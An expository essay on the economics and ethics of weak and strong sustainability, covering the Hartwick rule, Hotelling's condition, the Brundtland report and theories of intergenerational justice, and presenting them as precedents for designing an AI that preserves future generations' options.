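# Weak and strong sustainability as precedents for an AI that preserves future generations' options

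## The problem of leaving enough for later generations

Weak and strong sustainability are two rules about what one generation must leave to the next. Under the weak rule, people must maintain the total stock of capital, but machines, skills and knowledge can take the place of nature. Under the strong rule, they must preserve particular things, such as a fishery or a stable climate, that nothing else can replace. Economists have argued over the two rules for some fifty years. Their argument now also bears on AI design, because an instruction to an AI not to shrink people's future options is a rule of the same kind.

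Oil gives the simplest case. A country that finds oil can sell it and build schools with the money, or it can leave the oil in the ground. Guyana is selling its oil. According to Kaieteur News' *Guyana earned US$2.5B from oil in 2025, withdrew $2.4B* (2026), the country's oil fund took in US$2,510 million in 2025 and the government withdrew US$2,463 million, 55 per cent more than the year before. The law lets the government take all of the first billion dollars, 95 per cent of the second and 90 per cent of the third. The share drops to 10 per cent only above five billion, about twice what came in that year. The government may spend withdrawals only on "national development priorities" and disaster relief, but the fund's annual report doesn't list what the money bought, so it doesn't show whether Guyana's children are getting schools in exchange for the oil. They will at least inherit some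 savings. Mendoza (2026), in *Guyana's Oil Fund Passes a Turning Point as Withdrawals Fall*, put the fund at about US$4 billion in May 2026, with withdrawals due to fall that year for the first time.

In a 2023 referendum, 58.95 per cent of voters in Ecuador backed an end to drilling in Block 43-ITT, an oil field inside the Yasuní national park in the Amazon. The government closed the first of the block's 247 wells in August 2024, as Morales (2024) reported in *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero en amazónico Parque Nacional*. Two years later the Waorani, an Indigenous people of the region, were still demanding that the government finish closing the block, according to La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026). Most of the field was still running in September 2026, when a blown fuse stopped 161 wells and cut output by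 about 25,000 barrels, as Silva (2026) reported in *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*.

### Capital, and why the duty attaches to a stock

In this literature, capital means any stock that yields benefits over time, so Guyana's oil and Ecuador's forest both count. Produced capital is machines, buildings, roads and other assets that people make. Natural capital is the stocks that nature supplies, such as forests, fish, soil, minerals and a stable climate. Human capital is people's skills, health and working capacity, and it includes most of the value that a school produces.

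A stock can shrink for years while the income from it looks healthy. *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the United Nations' World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, made this complaint about forestry. Forestry accounts usually subtract the cost of cutting timber from the income it brings in, but they leave out the cost of regrowing the forest unless someone spends money on it. A country can therefore report good profits while logging makes it poorer. Anyone who wants to protect later generations has a reason to watch the stock.

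Herman Daly, an American ecological economist, gave a further reason in his part of Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski (1995), *Discussion of Wilfred Beckerman's article 'Sustainable Development'*. He argued that the living can pass on the capacity to produce but not well-being, since parents can leave their children a house and an education and the children may still make themselves miserable. Daly also borrowed an accounting idea from the British economist John Hicks, who had defined income as, roughly, what a person can spend in a period without ending it poorer. Daly wanted to count natural capital when deciding who has become poorer. He conceded that the definition by itself obliges nobody to live within their income, so the obligation has to come from ethics.

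Mainstream economists also arrived at the idea of maintaining a stock, but they started from the goal that consumption should never fall. In 1986 the growth theorist Robert Solow argued that this goal amounts to holding a suitably defined total of capital constant. However, Pezzey and Toman (2002), in *The Economics of Sustainability*, a review of 25 years of journal articles, point out that Solow's result assumes a constant interest rate. When people accumulate machines while a resource runs down, the interest rate falls, and the total has to grow just to keep consumption constant.

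### The two rules

Write P, N and H for the money value of produced, natural and human capital, at the same prices in both years. Weak sustainability is the rule that the total does not fall:

P + N + H next year ≥ P + N + H this year

Strong sustainability is the rule that each protected stock does not fall. If Nᵢ is the amount of one such stock, in tonnes of fish or hectares of forest, then

Nᵢ next year ≥ Nᵢ this year, for every stock i on the protected list

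Suppose a country owns oil worth 100, forest worth 60, and schools and skills worth 40. If it sells 30 worth of oil and invests all of the money in schooling, the total is still 200, so it has kept the weak rule. Felling half the forest and investing that 30 in schooling would also keep the weak rule, but it would break a strong rule that protects the forest. The oil sale would still be allowed if that strong rule didn't cover oil. Someone must therefore price every asset to apply the weak rule and list the protected assets to apply the strong one.

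Supporters of the strong rule disagree about how long the list should be. Daly wanted natural capital and produced capital each kept intact. Figuières, Guyomard and Rotillon (2010), in *Sustainable Development*, describe a narrower rule, under which at least some natural goods must stay above critical thresholds. Nobody in this debate defends a ban on extracting any minerals, which Daly called "absurdly strong sustainability". He would let a country use its oil as fast as it develops renewable substitutes, if the money it sets aside goes into new energy supplies or better energy efficiency. Spending that money on law schools or medical research would not count. By that standard, the schools in the opening case would not qualify either, however good they are.

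The weak rule assumes *unlimited* substitution between produced and natural capital, which Pezzey and Toman carefully distinguish from the stronger assumption of perfect substitution. People must always be able to make up for a further loss by adding enough of something else, but each lost barrel of oil may take more machinery to replace than the one before, and the last barrel may be impossible to replace. The rule is also commonly misread as requiring perfect substitution. Figuières and colleagues introduce it with that case, in which production could go on with no natural capital at all. Even unlimited substitution is a large assumption, and most of the history of the subject is a dispute over it.

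### From the limits to growth to the quarrel of the 1990s

Thomas Malthus worried about running out of land in 1798, and William Stanley Jevons about running out of British coal in 1865. The modern theory began as a reply to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows and others, which warned that continued growth could end in collapse through depletion and pollution. Solow told an audience the next year that he, like everyone else, had been "suckered into reading" it (quoted in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, a history of the controversy by Couix, 2019). Growth theory had mostly ignored natural resources until then, and Solow and others added a finite resource to it.

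Three papers from a single symposium in 1974 set the terms. All of them used a formula for output of this type:

Q = K^α × R^β × L^γ

Q is output, K is produced capital, R is the amount of the resource used up that year, and L is labour. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Output is zero without the resource, but it need not fall as R shrinks, so long as K grows fast enough. There is no limit to how much a given amount of the resource can help produce.

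Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal modelled a society that maximises well-being over time but discounts the future, giving later well-being less weight. Consumption may rise for a while, but then it sinks towards zero. Steady consumption is technically possible in the model, but discounting leaves distant generations with almost nothing. Figuières and colleagues note that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, giving up one euro now is worthwhile only if it brings at least €130 a century later.

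Joseph Stiglitz showed that technical progress can sustain consumption for later generations if the rate of progress divided by β exceeds the population growth rate. Solow took the harder case of no technical progress and a constant population, and found that people can keep consumption constant for ever only if α is larger than β, meaning that capital matters more to output than the resource does. John Hartwick's *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1976), which became a journal article in 1977, gives the savings rule that goes with this result. Consumption per head stays constant if each generation invests everything it earns from the resource beyond the cost of extraction. Economists later called this approach weak sustainability. Pezzey and Toman think it has probably influenced sustainability policy more than any other idea that clearly came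 from an economics journal.

Little changed in this debate until the Brundtland commission's 1987 report made "sustainable development" a phrase that every government could use. By 1989, one economist had collected more than sixty definitions of it. The commission's own position drew on both weak and strong sustainability. It accepted the use of oil and minerals where substitutes were likely to arrive in time, but called for the conservation of species, which cannot be replaced once lost.

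In the 1990s the disagreement hardened into two camps, environmental economists and ecological economists. Environmental economists applied the ordinary theory of prices and trade-offs to nature. Ecological economists, many of them following Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, started from the physics of matter and energy. Daly, Georgescu-Roegen's former student, argued that natural and produced capital are complements, so that each is of little use without the other. For example, fish stocks now limit the catch more than the number of boats does, and a fishing fleet would be worthless to later generations if there were no fish left. Pezzey and Toman see some truth in this, but object that Daly assumes more capital always means more of the same saws and nets, when it might mean a different technology. How far produced capital can replace natural capital has to be measured, and they complain that people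 on both sides preferred to call their own answer obvious.

Wilfred Beckerman, an Oxford economist, attacked both rules in 1994. He wrote that the strong rule was immoral because it could demand any sacrifice from poor people to save one resource, and that the weak rule added nothing to the ordinary aim of maximising welfare. Daly congratulated him on demolishing the weak rule. Both men seem to have been wrong about it, for the reason Pezzey and Toman give. A society that maximises discounted welfare can let consumption fall to nothing, as in Dasgupta and Heal's model, and the weak rule is meant to prevent that.

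Beckerman's reply to his critics in *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability', Sir?* (1995) was harder to answer. He asked by what principle they decide when protecting nature should give way to human needs. Daly would allow the use of a non-renewable resource if people would otherwise starve. Michael Jacobs, another of the critics, would usually choose clean drinking water for the poor over the survival of a few more species of beetle. These exceptions are sensible, but a strong sustainability rule that allows them needs a principle for deciding when they apply, and neither critic had offered one.

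In the last big exchange, in 1997, Daly mocked the 1974 models as recipes in which a cook makes a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using larger bowls. Stiglitz replied in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* (1997) that the models concern the next 50 to 60 years and that no one takes their infinite horizon seriously. That is a big concession for a theory about distant generations, and it is hard to reconcile with Solow's 1974 paper, which, as Couix observes, implies a long-run reading. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz never said clearly what their "substitution" stood for in the real world, and their opponents never managed to derive a limit on economic value from limits on materials and energy. The debate remains unresolved, though it has since become less central to economics.

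### What the author of such a rule has to settle

Anyone who writes a rule of this kind has to make four choices, and the two oil countries show how much hangs on each.

1. What do people owe to those who come later? It might be a level of well-being, or the means to reach one. The economist Page (1982), in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, contrasted two views of justice between generations, one of which looks at each generation's total well-being and discounts the later ones. His title names the alternative.
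2. Which stock carries the duty? Guyana's fund took in about US$47 million more than it paid out in 2025, so a minister who watches the fund can report a small gain. A geologist who watches the oil field will report a loss.
3. Which parts may people exchange, and for what? Hartwick would accept any productive investment in return for oil, Daly only another source of energy or a way of using less. The answer may also depend on whether the rule has to hold for fifty years or for ever.
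4. Against what baseline do they measure a loss? The baseline is the state or path with which they compare the present one. For Yasuní it could be the forest before the first well, the forest on the day of the vote, or the forest as it would have become with drilling. A paper from the French Development Agency, *A strong sustainability approach to development trajectories* (2022), starts by rejecting substitution between kinds of capital and still treats the "good condition" at which a society aims as a social construct. Ecologists can describe the states on offer, but they cannot pick one on society's behalf.

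A choice left out of the text still gets made. For example, a rule that only compares each year with the one before uses the previous year as its baseline, whether or not its author thought about that.

The designer of an option-preserving AI faces the same four choices. Such an AI has an objective or constraint against reducing the options open to people later, where an option is an outcome that people could still bring about if they chose to. For example, a government might ask the AI to plan its water supply. Every dam closes some options, since nobody can farm the flooded valley, and opens others downstream. If the designer forbids the AI to close any option at all, it can build nothing, and the region remains as prone to drought as before. If the designer lets it trade any option for others of equal estimated worth, it may flood the only habitat of a fish species in return for cheap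 power. If people later decide that the estimate was wrong, taking down the dam will not bring the fish back.

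## Deciding what is owed: needs, well-being or options

A generation might owe its successors enough to meet their needs, a life as good as its own, or a range of options to choose from. These usually go together, since a ruined country offers none of them. The American philosopher Bryan Norton devised a case in which they don't, which Afeissa (2008) quotes at length in *The Transformative value of Ecological Pragmatism*. Suppose the living efficiently turn every wilderness into mines, farmland, timber plantations and shopping centres, and invest part of the proceeds, so that their heirs are far richer than they were. The heirs can buy almost anything, but they have no natural forest left to walk in. Norton thought the living had harmed their heirs despite making them richer.

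This paved-over country is a good test for any rule about what later generations are owed. The parents did nothing wrong under a rule about income, but they probably broke a rule about choices.

### What the Brundtland commission wrote

The Brundtland commission's 1987 report defines sustainable development as development that meets the needs of the present "without compromising the ...". This famous definition opens chapter 2, but few people quote the fourteen paragraphs that follow it.

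The Brundtland commission gave "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor, such as food, clothing, shelter and jobs. Because a need in this sense is a threshold, Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, classes the criterion as sufficientarian, meaning that it concerns whether people have enough, not whether they have as much as others. A generation could live in luxury, leave its heirs only adequate food and housing, and still meet the criterion. The commission seems not to have wanted this. In paragraph 4 it asked for everyone to have "the opportunity to satisfy their aspirations for a better life", and the political scientist Langhelle thinks its main goal was to reconcile needs with equal opportunities and physical limits.

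Supporters of weak sustainability can cite several of the commission's paragraphs. Paragraph 10 says that there is no fixed level of population or resource use beyond which disaster follows, and that knowledge and technology can increase how much the resource base can support. In paragraph 11, the commission accepted that people cannot preserve every ecosystem intact. They may reduce a forest in one part of a river basin and extend it in another, if they have taken into account soil erosion, water flows and the loss of genetic variety. Paragraph 15 ends the passage by referring to the "potential to meet human needs and aspirations", without specifying any particular stock.

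A supporter of strong sustainability can answer with paragraph 9, where the commission wrote that development must "at a minimum" not endanger the atmosphere, waters, soils and living beings. It gave countries no way to pay for an exemption. The commission also required the conservation of plant and animal species in paragraph 13 and called for sustaining the ecosystem's "overall integrity" in paragraph 14. Even the hopeful paragraph 10 ends with a warning about "ultimate limits".

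Both readings appear in paragraph 12, on oil and minerals. The commission let people use them at a pace that depends on how critical the resource is and how likely substitutes are, then asked that depletion "foreclose as few future options as possible". The meaning depends on what counts as an option. If it is the chance to burn a particular barrel, every barrel burned closes one, and a country would have to leave all its oil in the ground, which the commission had just said it need not do. If it is an outcome, such as a warm house in winter, a country can burn the barrel and keep the option open by building wind farms in time. The second meaning fits the rest of the paragraph better, and it permits a good deal of drilling. It also explains why the commission was much stricter about extinction, which "can greatly limit the options of future generations", since nobody can build a substitute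 for a lost species of wild wheat.

Norton (1992), in *Sustainability, Human Welfare, and Ecosystem Health*, read the commission less generously. Because its definition mentions only the limits that technology and social organisation impose, he inferred that the commission saw no limits in nature, so that some new invention could in principle overcome any shortage. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it doesn't fit the rest of the chapter, which refers to "ultimate limits" nine paragraphs later.

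The parents who paved over their country kept the rule in the famous sentence, because their heirs can meet their own needs many times over. But they broke the rule in paragraph 13 if any species lived only in the wilderness, as many surely did.

### Solow's general capacity

Robert Solow gave the best-known answer by an economist in *Sustainability*, a 1991 lecture at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. He objected to a UNESCO formula under which each generation should leave water, air and soil as pure as it found them. People who followed it could not dig up minerals or build roads or dams. He argued that leaving the world as they found it was neither feasible nor, on reflection, desirable. In his view, each generation owes its successors a general capacity to be as well off as it is, rather than any particular object, such as a species of fish or a tract of forest.

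Solow (1992), in *An almost practical step toward sustainability*, set out what goes into that capacity. It includes minerals, but also factories, technical knowledge and the general level of education. Each generation must replace what it takes out and leave the next one able to do the same. The form of the replacement doesn't matter, because people value most natural resources only for what they do. (How much a country must put back is the subject of the Hartwick rule.)

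Solow said that on a sustainable path every future generation has "the option of being as well off as its predecessors". His disagreement with the defenders of options is therefore smaller than it seems. He would guarantee later people one option, a certain standard of living, while the defenders of options want to guarantee a range.

Solow made an exception for unique and irreplaceable assets such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial. In 1991 he thought that people may save a landscape for its own sake but shouldn't say that sustainability requires it. In 1992 he made the exception part of the duty itself. He called it rare and warned that nobody could extend it to everything, but he gave no test for which assets qualify. Beckerman's complaint that Daly and Jacobs allowed exceptions without a principle therefore applies to Solow too. On his account, the parents of the paved-over country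 did their duty unless one of the valleys they mined was unique and irreplaceable in the way Yosemite is.

Solow admitted in the 1991 lecture that the living don't know what tastes or technology later people will have. That ignorance makes it attractive to leave them a general capacity, much as a wedding guest who doesn't know the couple's taste gives them money.

Solow also raised a paradox about the poor. Anyone who worries about people who may be poor in a century ought to worry at least as much about people who are poor now. The Brundtland commission had argued similarly in paragraph 3 that concern for fairness between generations "must logically be extended to equity within each generation". Solow accepted this logic but pointed out that the two aims compete for the same money, because poor people need to consume more, and a country that consumes more has less left to invest for the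 future. The conflict is weaker where the extra spending feeds and schools children, because that adds to human capital, but it is hard to deny where the money goes to old people.

### Heirs who do not miss what they lost

People who promise well-being to later generations can also shape what those generations will want. The political theorist Edward Page (2007) points out in *Intergenerational Justice of What* that this is a problem for any rule that measures well-being by how far people satisfy their desires. People adapt their desires to what they can get. Later generations might learn to like a warmer and wetter climate, and such a measure would then not show the harm done to them. Similarly, children who grow up without forests in the paved-over country may never want one.

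In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1997), the British political philosopher Brian Barry argued that we should sustain the opportunity for later people to live well by whatever conception of a good life they adopt. He rejected sustaining the satisfaction of wants. He imagined people who are happy to walk on artificial turf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead, and thought that something horrible must have happened to them if they didn't miss the real ones. He also rejected sustaining a good life as the present generation conceives it, because people should form their own idea of a good life and their ancestors have no business choosing for them.

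This requires conditions that suit a wide range of conceptions of a good life. Some of these conditions are easy to predict, since everyone will need food, clean water, housing, health care and education. Barry added the possibility of living in a world where nature is not entirely subordinate to consumer satisfaction, which the paved-over country does not offer.

If it is presumptuous to decide what later people should value, it is hard to see how Barry can pity them for liking plastic trees. *Should Future Generations be Content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* (2016) offers a way to resolve this. It argues that people are autonomous only if they have adequate options, and that a world with no living things except humans doesn't provide them, however comfortable it is. This argument doesn't require judging anyone's taste, because leaving people forests lets them choose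 between real and plastic trees, a choice they wouldn't have if they inherited only plastic ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a similar danger, that the living may leave later people with an "inadequate range" of options. But how many options are adequate? An adequate range is a minimum standard, as needs are for the Brundtland commission. The parents of the paved-over country might have met that minimum by keeping a few large parks.

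Barry held that the living owe equal opportunity to a future population no larger than today's, and that if later people choose to have more children, they must bear the consequences themselves. Anyone drafting such a duty would have to adopt or reject this limit. Barry also expected injustice now to lead almost inevitably to injustice within future generations, so relieving present poverty is part of what the living owe the future. This is, in effect, an answer to Solow's paradox.

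Barry had earlier asked for less. In a 1989 passage that Edward Page quotes, he required only that depletion leave later generations no worse off in "productive capacity", which is close to Solow's position. Edward Page objects to such accounts because some losses, such as that of an animal species or an ancestral home, may be impossible to compensate for, and because two people with the same resources can lead very different lives if one of them is ill. A theorist can deal with illness by counting health and talents as resources too, but then a generation could wreck the climate and still meet its obligations by altering its descendants' genes so that they thrive in the heat. Edward Page prefers to measure capabilities, roughly what people are able to do and to be.

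### Conserving options

Edith Brown Weiss, an American professor of international law, argues like Solow that nobody can predict what later generations will value, so the living must leave them the means to satisfy their own values. Solow takes those means to be a general productive capacity, but for Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, they include variety in nature itself.

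She borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, imagining a generation that doesn't know when in history it will live. That generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation does, and to be able to use it. From this she derived three duties for the living: to conserve options, meaning the diversity of natural and cultural resources; to conserve quality, so that the planet is on balance no worse than before; and to conserve fair access to what they pass on.

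Crops show how income can rise while options shrink. Farmers have widely adopted strains that yield more but are more vulnerable to a changing climate, and many wild varieties that could help farmers adapt, for instance to drought, are disappearing. Weiss proposed collecting the seeds of neglected crops and preserving what traditional peoples know about useful plants. Her remedy is attractive because it restores options without requiring anyone to give up the higher yields.

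Solow and Weiss each seem right about part of the problem. Money is a good gift to people whose tastes we don't know, but it can't buy them an extinct plant. Not knowing what future people will want is therefore a reason to leave them a general capacity to produce things that can be made again, and to protect separately the things that can't. It may also be a reason to delay irreversible steps until people know more, and economists have a theory of what such waiting is worth.

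Weiss wanted principles that would not let the living ignore later generations, but would not demand unreasonable sacrifices of the living for needs that nobody can specify. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) summarises her options principle as a duty not to "unduly restrict" later choices, and a drafter would have to define "unduly". The paved-over country fails this principle under any likely definition, though it might still satisfy her quality principle if its air and water were clean enough to make up for the loss of its forests.

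Norton argued that a purely economic account misses the harm. If every gain and loss can be converted into units of welfare, parents who leave their children richer cannot have wronged them, because the children can spend the money on substitutes. This reasoning works only if everything has a substitute, an assumption he called the Principle of Infinite Intersubstitutability. His example was the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that people hunted to extinction. In 1900 someone could have counted the profits from overhunting as a benefit to the future, because they could be invested in developing new sources of protein.

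Norton proposed sorting decisions by how bad their effects could be and how easily later people could reverse them. A generation that fills every rubbish dump may force its grandchildren to give up disposable nappies, but it can compensate them with money or know-how. Neither would compensate them for a climate in which civilisation fails, so the duty to prevent that can't be traded against other benefits. For the gravest cases, Norton also suggested a slightly softer rule, the safe minimum standard, under which people protect a species or a natural process as long as the costs are bearable. This gives Beckerman part of the principle he asked for, although "bearable" still needs a definition.

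Afeissa explains that Norton's later work separated options from opportunities. For Norton, an option is a natural resource that is there for people to use or enjoy. They have an opportunity only if they also have the money, political rights and physical ability to use it. If armed guards keep people out of a forest, it is an option for them but not an opportunity. Norton's "opportunity" is closer to what people ordinarily mean by an option.

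The distinction weakens Norton's own example a little. Money is one of the conditions for using an option, so the heirs in the paved-over country can travel, study or retire early in ways their parents couldn't. On a simple count, they have probably gained more choices than they lost. This is harder to see in Norton's companion story, in which a rich widower leaves his daughters a generous income for life on condition that they never go to college. A daughter who wants to go is clearly worse off, but her father has forbidden something she wants, and nobody in the paved-over country has forbidden anything. The heirs there have permanently lost a whole kind of experience. Norton can call that a harm, despite everything they gained, only if he holds that some options matter more than others. His 2005 definition of sustainability includes this view, since it requires earlier generations not to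 close off "important and valued options".

Norton left each community to decide which options to preserve for future generations. Afeissa asks what anyone can do when a community chooses badly, or when a problem needs many countries to cooperate, and says Norton's 607-page book hardly mentions global warming.

### An emissions budget as future freedom

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a question of this kind for a whole country in an order of 24 March 2021, which ruled on complaints by a group of mostly young people against the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The act set yearly limits on greenhouse gas emissions up to 2030 but left later limits largely open. The judges used an estimate from the German Advisory Council on the Environment that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward, as its share of a global budget with a two-in-three chance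 of holding warming to 1.75 degrees. The act would have let Germany use up most of its share by 2030.

Almost everything people do, from heating a flat to visiting a relative, still causes emissions. The court reasoned that once the carbon budget is nearly gone, the state can protect the climate only by severely restricting such activities. By allowing high emissions in the 2020s, the act was therefore already restricting people's freedom in the 2030s. The judges found the act partly unconstitutional and ordered parliament to specify how emissions would fall after 2030. Parliament did so within months and also moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

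The judges did not treat the carbon budget as valuable in itself. They accepted that people will lose less freedom if carbon-free ways of heating and travelling exist by the time the budget runs out, so a country can make up for using its budget by developing these alternatives. Spending the proceeds on concert halls would not make up for it, even if the next generation were much richer as a result. This is close to Daly's condition for using up oil.

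The ruling concerned only the freedom of living complainants later in their own lives. The court held that people not yet born have no fundamental rights, although Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations as well. The argument from freedom would probably not have saved the wilderness in the paved-over country, because the rich heirs there face no rationing or bans. Article 20a would be a better basis for protecting it, because the state's duty under that article does not depend on anyone's plans for the wilderness.

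## Replacing what is used up: the Hartwick rule

Germany's carbon budget is a fixed stock that shrinks with use, like an oil field. Mitra, Asheim and colleagues (2012) point out in *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* that economists can analyse both with the same model, because in the very long run the atmosphere can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before the climate changes seriously. Under the weak rule, a generation that uses part of such a stock must replace what it uses with something else. The Hartwick rule sets the yearly amount at the entire resource rent, which is what the resource sells for minus the full cost of extracting it.

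Hartwick needed only three pages to publish the result in 1977. Twenty-five years later, economists were still arguing about what he had proved.

### The model

Hartwick used the Dasgupta-Heal-Solow model, which comes from the 1974 symposium. It has a single good, which people can either consume or turn into machines. With a constant number of workers, the earlier formula for output shrinks to:

Q = K^a × R^b

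K is again produced capital and R the resource used that year, while a and b replace α and β. In this model, extraction costs nothing, so the rent is the resource's whole price. Machines never wear out, and nobody discovers more of the resource.

The model also has two prices. The rent per unit of the resource, p, is the output that one more unit would add, which is bQ/R. Total rent is therefore bQ, a fixed share of output. The interest rate, i, is the output that one more unit of capital would add each year, which is aQ/K.

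Solow chose this formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, because it is the one case in which the question is hard. In a footnote that Mitra and colleagues quote, he wrote that "only the Cobb-Douglas will do". In this formula, the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource (a number for how easily one replaces the other) is exactly 1. If it were higher, people could produce without the resource and there would be no problem to solve. If it were lower, each unit of the resource could yield only a limited amount of output, however many machines people had, and a finite stock could not support constant consumption for ever. Whether real economies resemble Solow's case is an empirical question, but measurement may not settle it. Dasgupta and Heal showed that if the elasticity varies, the answer depends on its value as the amount of resource per machine falls towards zero,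 and no economy has got anywhere near that point.

### Why consumption stays constant

The proof depends on a condition that takes its name from the American economist Harold Hotelling. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel today and earn interest on the money, or leave the barrel in the ground. If the rent per barrel grows more slowly than the interest rate, the owner does better to sell everything now. If it grows faster, the owner does better to wait. Owners will sell some and keep some only if the rent per unit rises at the rate of interest:

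Δp = i × p

Here Δ means the change over a year or, strictly, over a very short time. If this condition fails, people could move some extraction to a different date and consume more at one time without consuming less at any other.

*Investment Rules and Time Invariance under Population Growth* (Asheim, Hartwick and Mitra, 2020) gives a short derivation, which runs as follows when population is constant.

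1. Let Y be output minus rent: Y = Q − pR.
2. Output changes because people have more capital and use a different amount of the resource. Each extra unit of capital adds i and each extra unit of the resource adds p, so ΔQ = iΔK + pΔR.
3. Total rent changes because both the amount used and the price change, so Δ(pR) = pΔR + RΔp.
4. Subtracting the change in rent from the change in output leaves ΔY = iΔK − RΔp.
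5. By Hotelling's condition, RΔp equals i × pR, so ΔY = i × (ΔK − pR).
6. ΔK is investment. If people invest exactly the rent, the bracket is zero and Y stays constant. Consumption is output minus investment, which now equals output minus rent, so consumption is Y and stays constant too.

The resource gets more expensive each year, and the income from machines bought with the previous year's rent is just enough to cover the increase.

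Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, and a country starts with 100 units of capital and 2.56 units of the resource. It uses the resource at a rate of 0.0256 a year at first, so its output is 10 × 0.4 = 4. The rent is a quarter of output, or 1. The country invests that and consumes the other 3. Its capital then grows by 1 each year, and it can keep output at 4 with less and less of the resource.

| Year | Capital | Resource used per year | Resource left | Rent per unit | Interest rate | Consumption |
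|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0256 | 2.56 | 39 | 2% | 3 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.0064 | 1.28 | 156 | 1% | 3 |
| 300 | 400 | 0.0016 | 0.64 | 625 | 0.5% | 3 |

Half the resource remains after 100 years and a quarter after 300, and it never runs out. Each time capital doubles, the country needs a quarter as much of the resource per year. Over unlimited time, these shrinking amounts add up to exactly 2.56. The amount needed falls with the *square* of capital because a is twice b. If a and b were equal, it would fall in proportion to capital, and the yearly amounts would eventually add up to more than any stock. This is why Solow's result requires a to be larger than b.

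The table also illustrates Pezzey and Toman's warning about falling interest rates. At the start, the machines and the resource in the ground are each worth 100. A century later, at that year's prices, each is worth 200. A statistician could report that the country's wealth had doubled, although its people can't consume more than before.

Mitra and colleagues point out a more attractive property of the rule, which is that it produces the most new capital from each unit of the resource for a given level of consumption. In the example, the country initially gains 39 units of capital per unit of resource. It would gain about 34 if it used the resource twice as fast and invested all the extra output, and only about 28 if it used the resource half as fast. But the rule gives the best rate of investment only for a given level of consumption, and the country still has to choose that level correctly.

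### A country that obeys the rule and runs out

Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002), in *The Hartwick Rule*, showed that a country can obey the rule every year and still impoverish later generations. If the same country starts with the same stocks but consumes 6 a year, it initially uses the resource at a rate of 0.41 a year and produces 8. The rent is again a quarter of output, so the country invests 2. Capital grows, extraction slows, output stays at 8 and the rent per unit rises at the rate of interest, as Hotelling's condition requires. After about 7.1 years the resource is gone, and the country can't produce anything with its 114 units of capital.

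In this model, investing a quarter of output satisfies the Hartwick rule, however large the output. The mistake was in the prices. *Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, says that Hotelling's rule determines how fast the rent grows and the stock determines its level. When the country consumed 6, the rent started at 4.9 per unit and grew at the right rate, but it should have started at 39. A starting rent of 4.9 would have been right for a country with 20.48 units in the ground, eight times the actual stock. At 39 per unit, the country was using up 16 worth of the resource a year, twice its whole output, and investing 2 clearly did not make up for that.

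Investing the rent even made the resource run out sooner, because the country used most of it to build machines, which could not run once the resource was gone. If the country had consumed 6 and invested nothing, it would have needed an output of only 6, and the resource would have lasted almost twenty years.

An eightfold error is very large, though. Suppose a country overestimates its stock, consumes the most that the imaginary stock could support for ever, and invests the rent. How long it lasts depends heavily on the size of the error:

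| Estimate of the stock | Consumption | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | Never |
| 10% too high | 3.1 | About 970 |
| Twice the true stock | 3.8 | About 79 |
| Eight times the true stock | 6.0 | About 7 |

A country that is wrong by a tenth has centuries to notice the error, but one that is wrong by a factor of eight has very little time. If the second country discovers its error after five years, it can still keep consumption constant for ever, but only at about 2 instead of 3.

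Real prices are also unlikely to follow Hotelling's condition as closely as they do here. Solow admitted in his 1992 lecture that everyday market prices don't reflect the necessary foresight, and that the prices of natural resources are "famous for their volatility". Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023), in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*, argue that the condition doesn't follow from the simple models economists use to justify it and is therefore an extra assumption. Most economists would disagree. Either way, step 5 of the derivation needs prices to follow the condition, and if they don't, a country that invests the rents it actually earns loses the rule's guarantee.

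### Why the sign of net investment can mislead

The collapse might result only from owners being short-sighted. Anyone who had held back a little of the resource until just after year 7.1 could have sold it at an enormous profit, so far-sighted owners would not have let it run out so suddenly. Asheim and colleagues accept this point and give another example, in which everyone foresees everything.

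In this example, people invest exactly the rent for some years. Then they raise their consumption sharply and start consuming their machines, which the model allows. They time this so that the machines and the resource run out on the same day, and consumption then falls to zero. No owner could have gained by selling earlier or later. Yet consumption in the early years, when net investment was zero, may already have been too high to last.

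The prices in this example are correct, given what people are going to do. People in the distant future will consume nothing, so they will not pay for the resource, which makes it cheap today. A small investment then seems to make up for depleting it. Asheim and colleagues conclude that the price of natural capital today depends on how much distant generations will consume. The test is therefore circular, because a statistician checking whether later generations will be well provided for needs prices that already depend on the answer.

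A country is unlikely to plan the date of its own extinction, but Asheim and Pezzey independently found a more ordinary case in 1994. If a society maximises well-being over time and discounts the future, as economists' models usually assume, then for some discount rate its net investment is positive at first, even though it is already consuming more than its stocks can support for ever.

The test can also fail in the other direction. Asheim and colleagues describe a country with a very large stock of the resource that runs down its capital for a while, then saves for a long time, and follows Hartwick's rule from then on. If it saves for long enough, its consumption in the early years is lower than it could have sustained from the start, even though net investment is negative. The resource is expensive today because the country's distant generations will be rich and will want it, so using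 even a little looks like a heavy loss.

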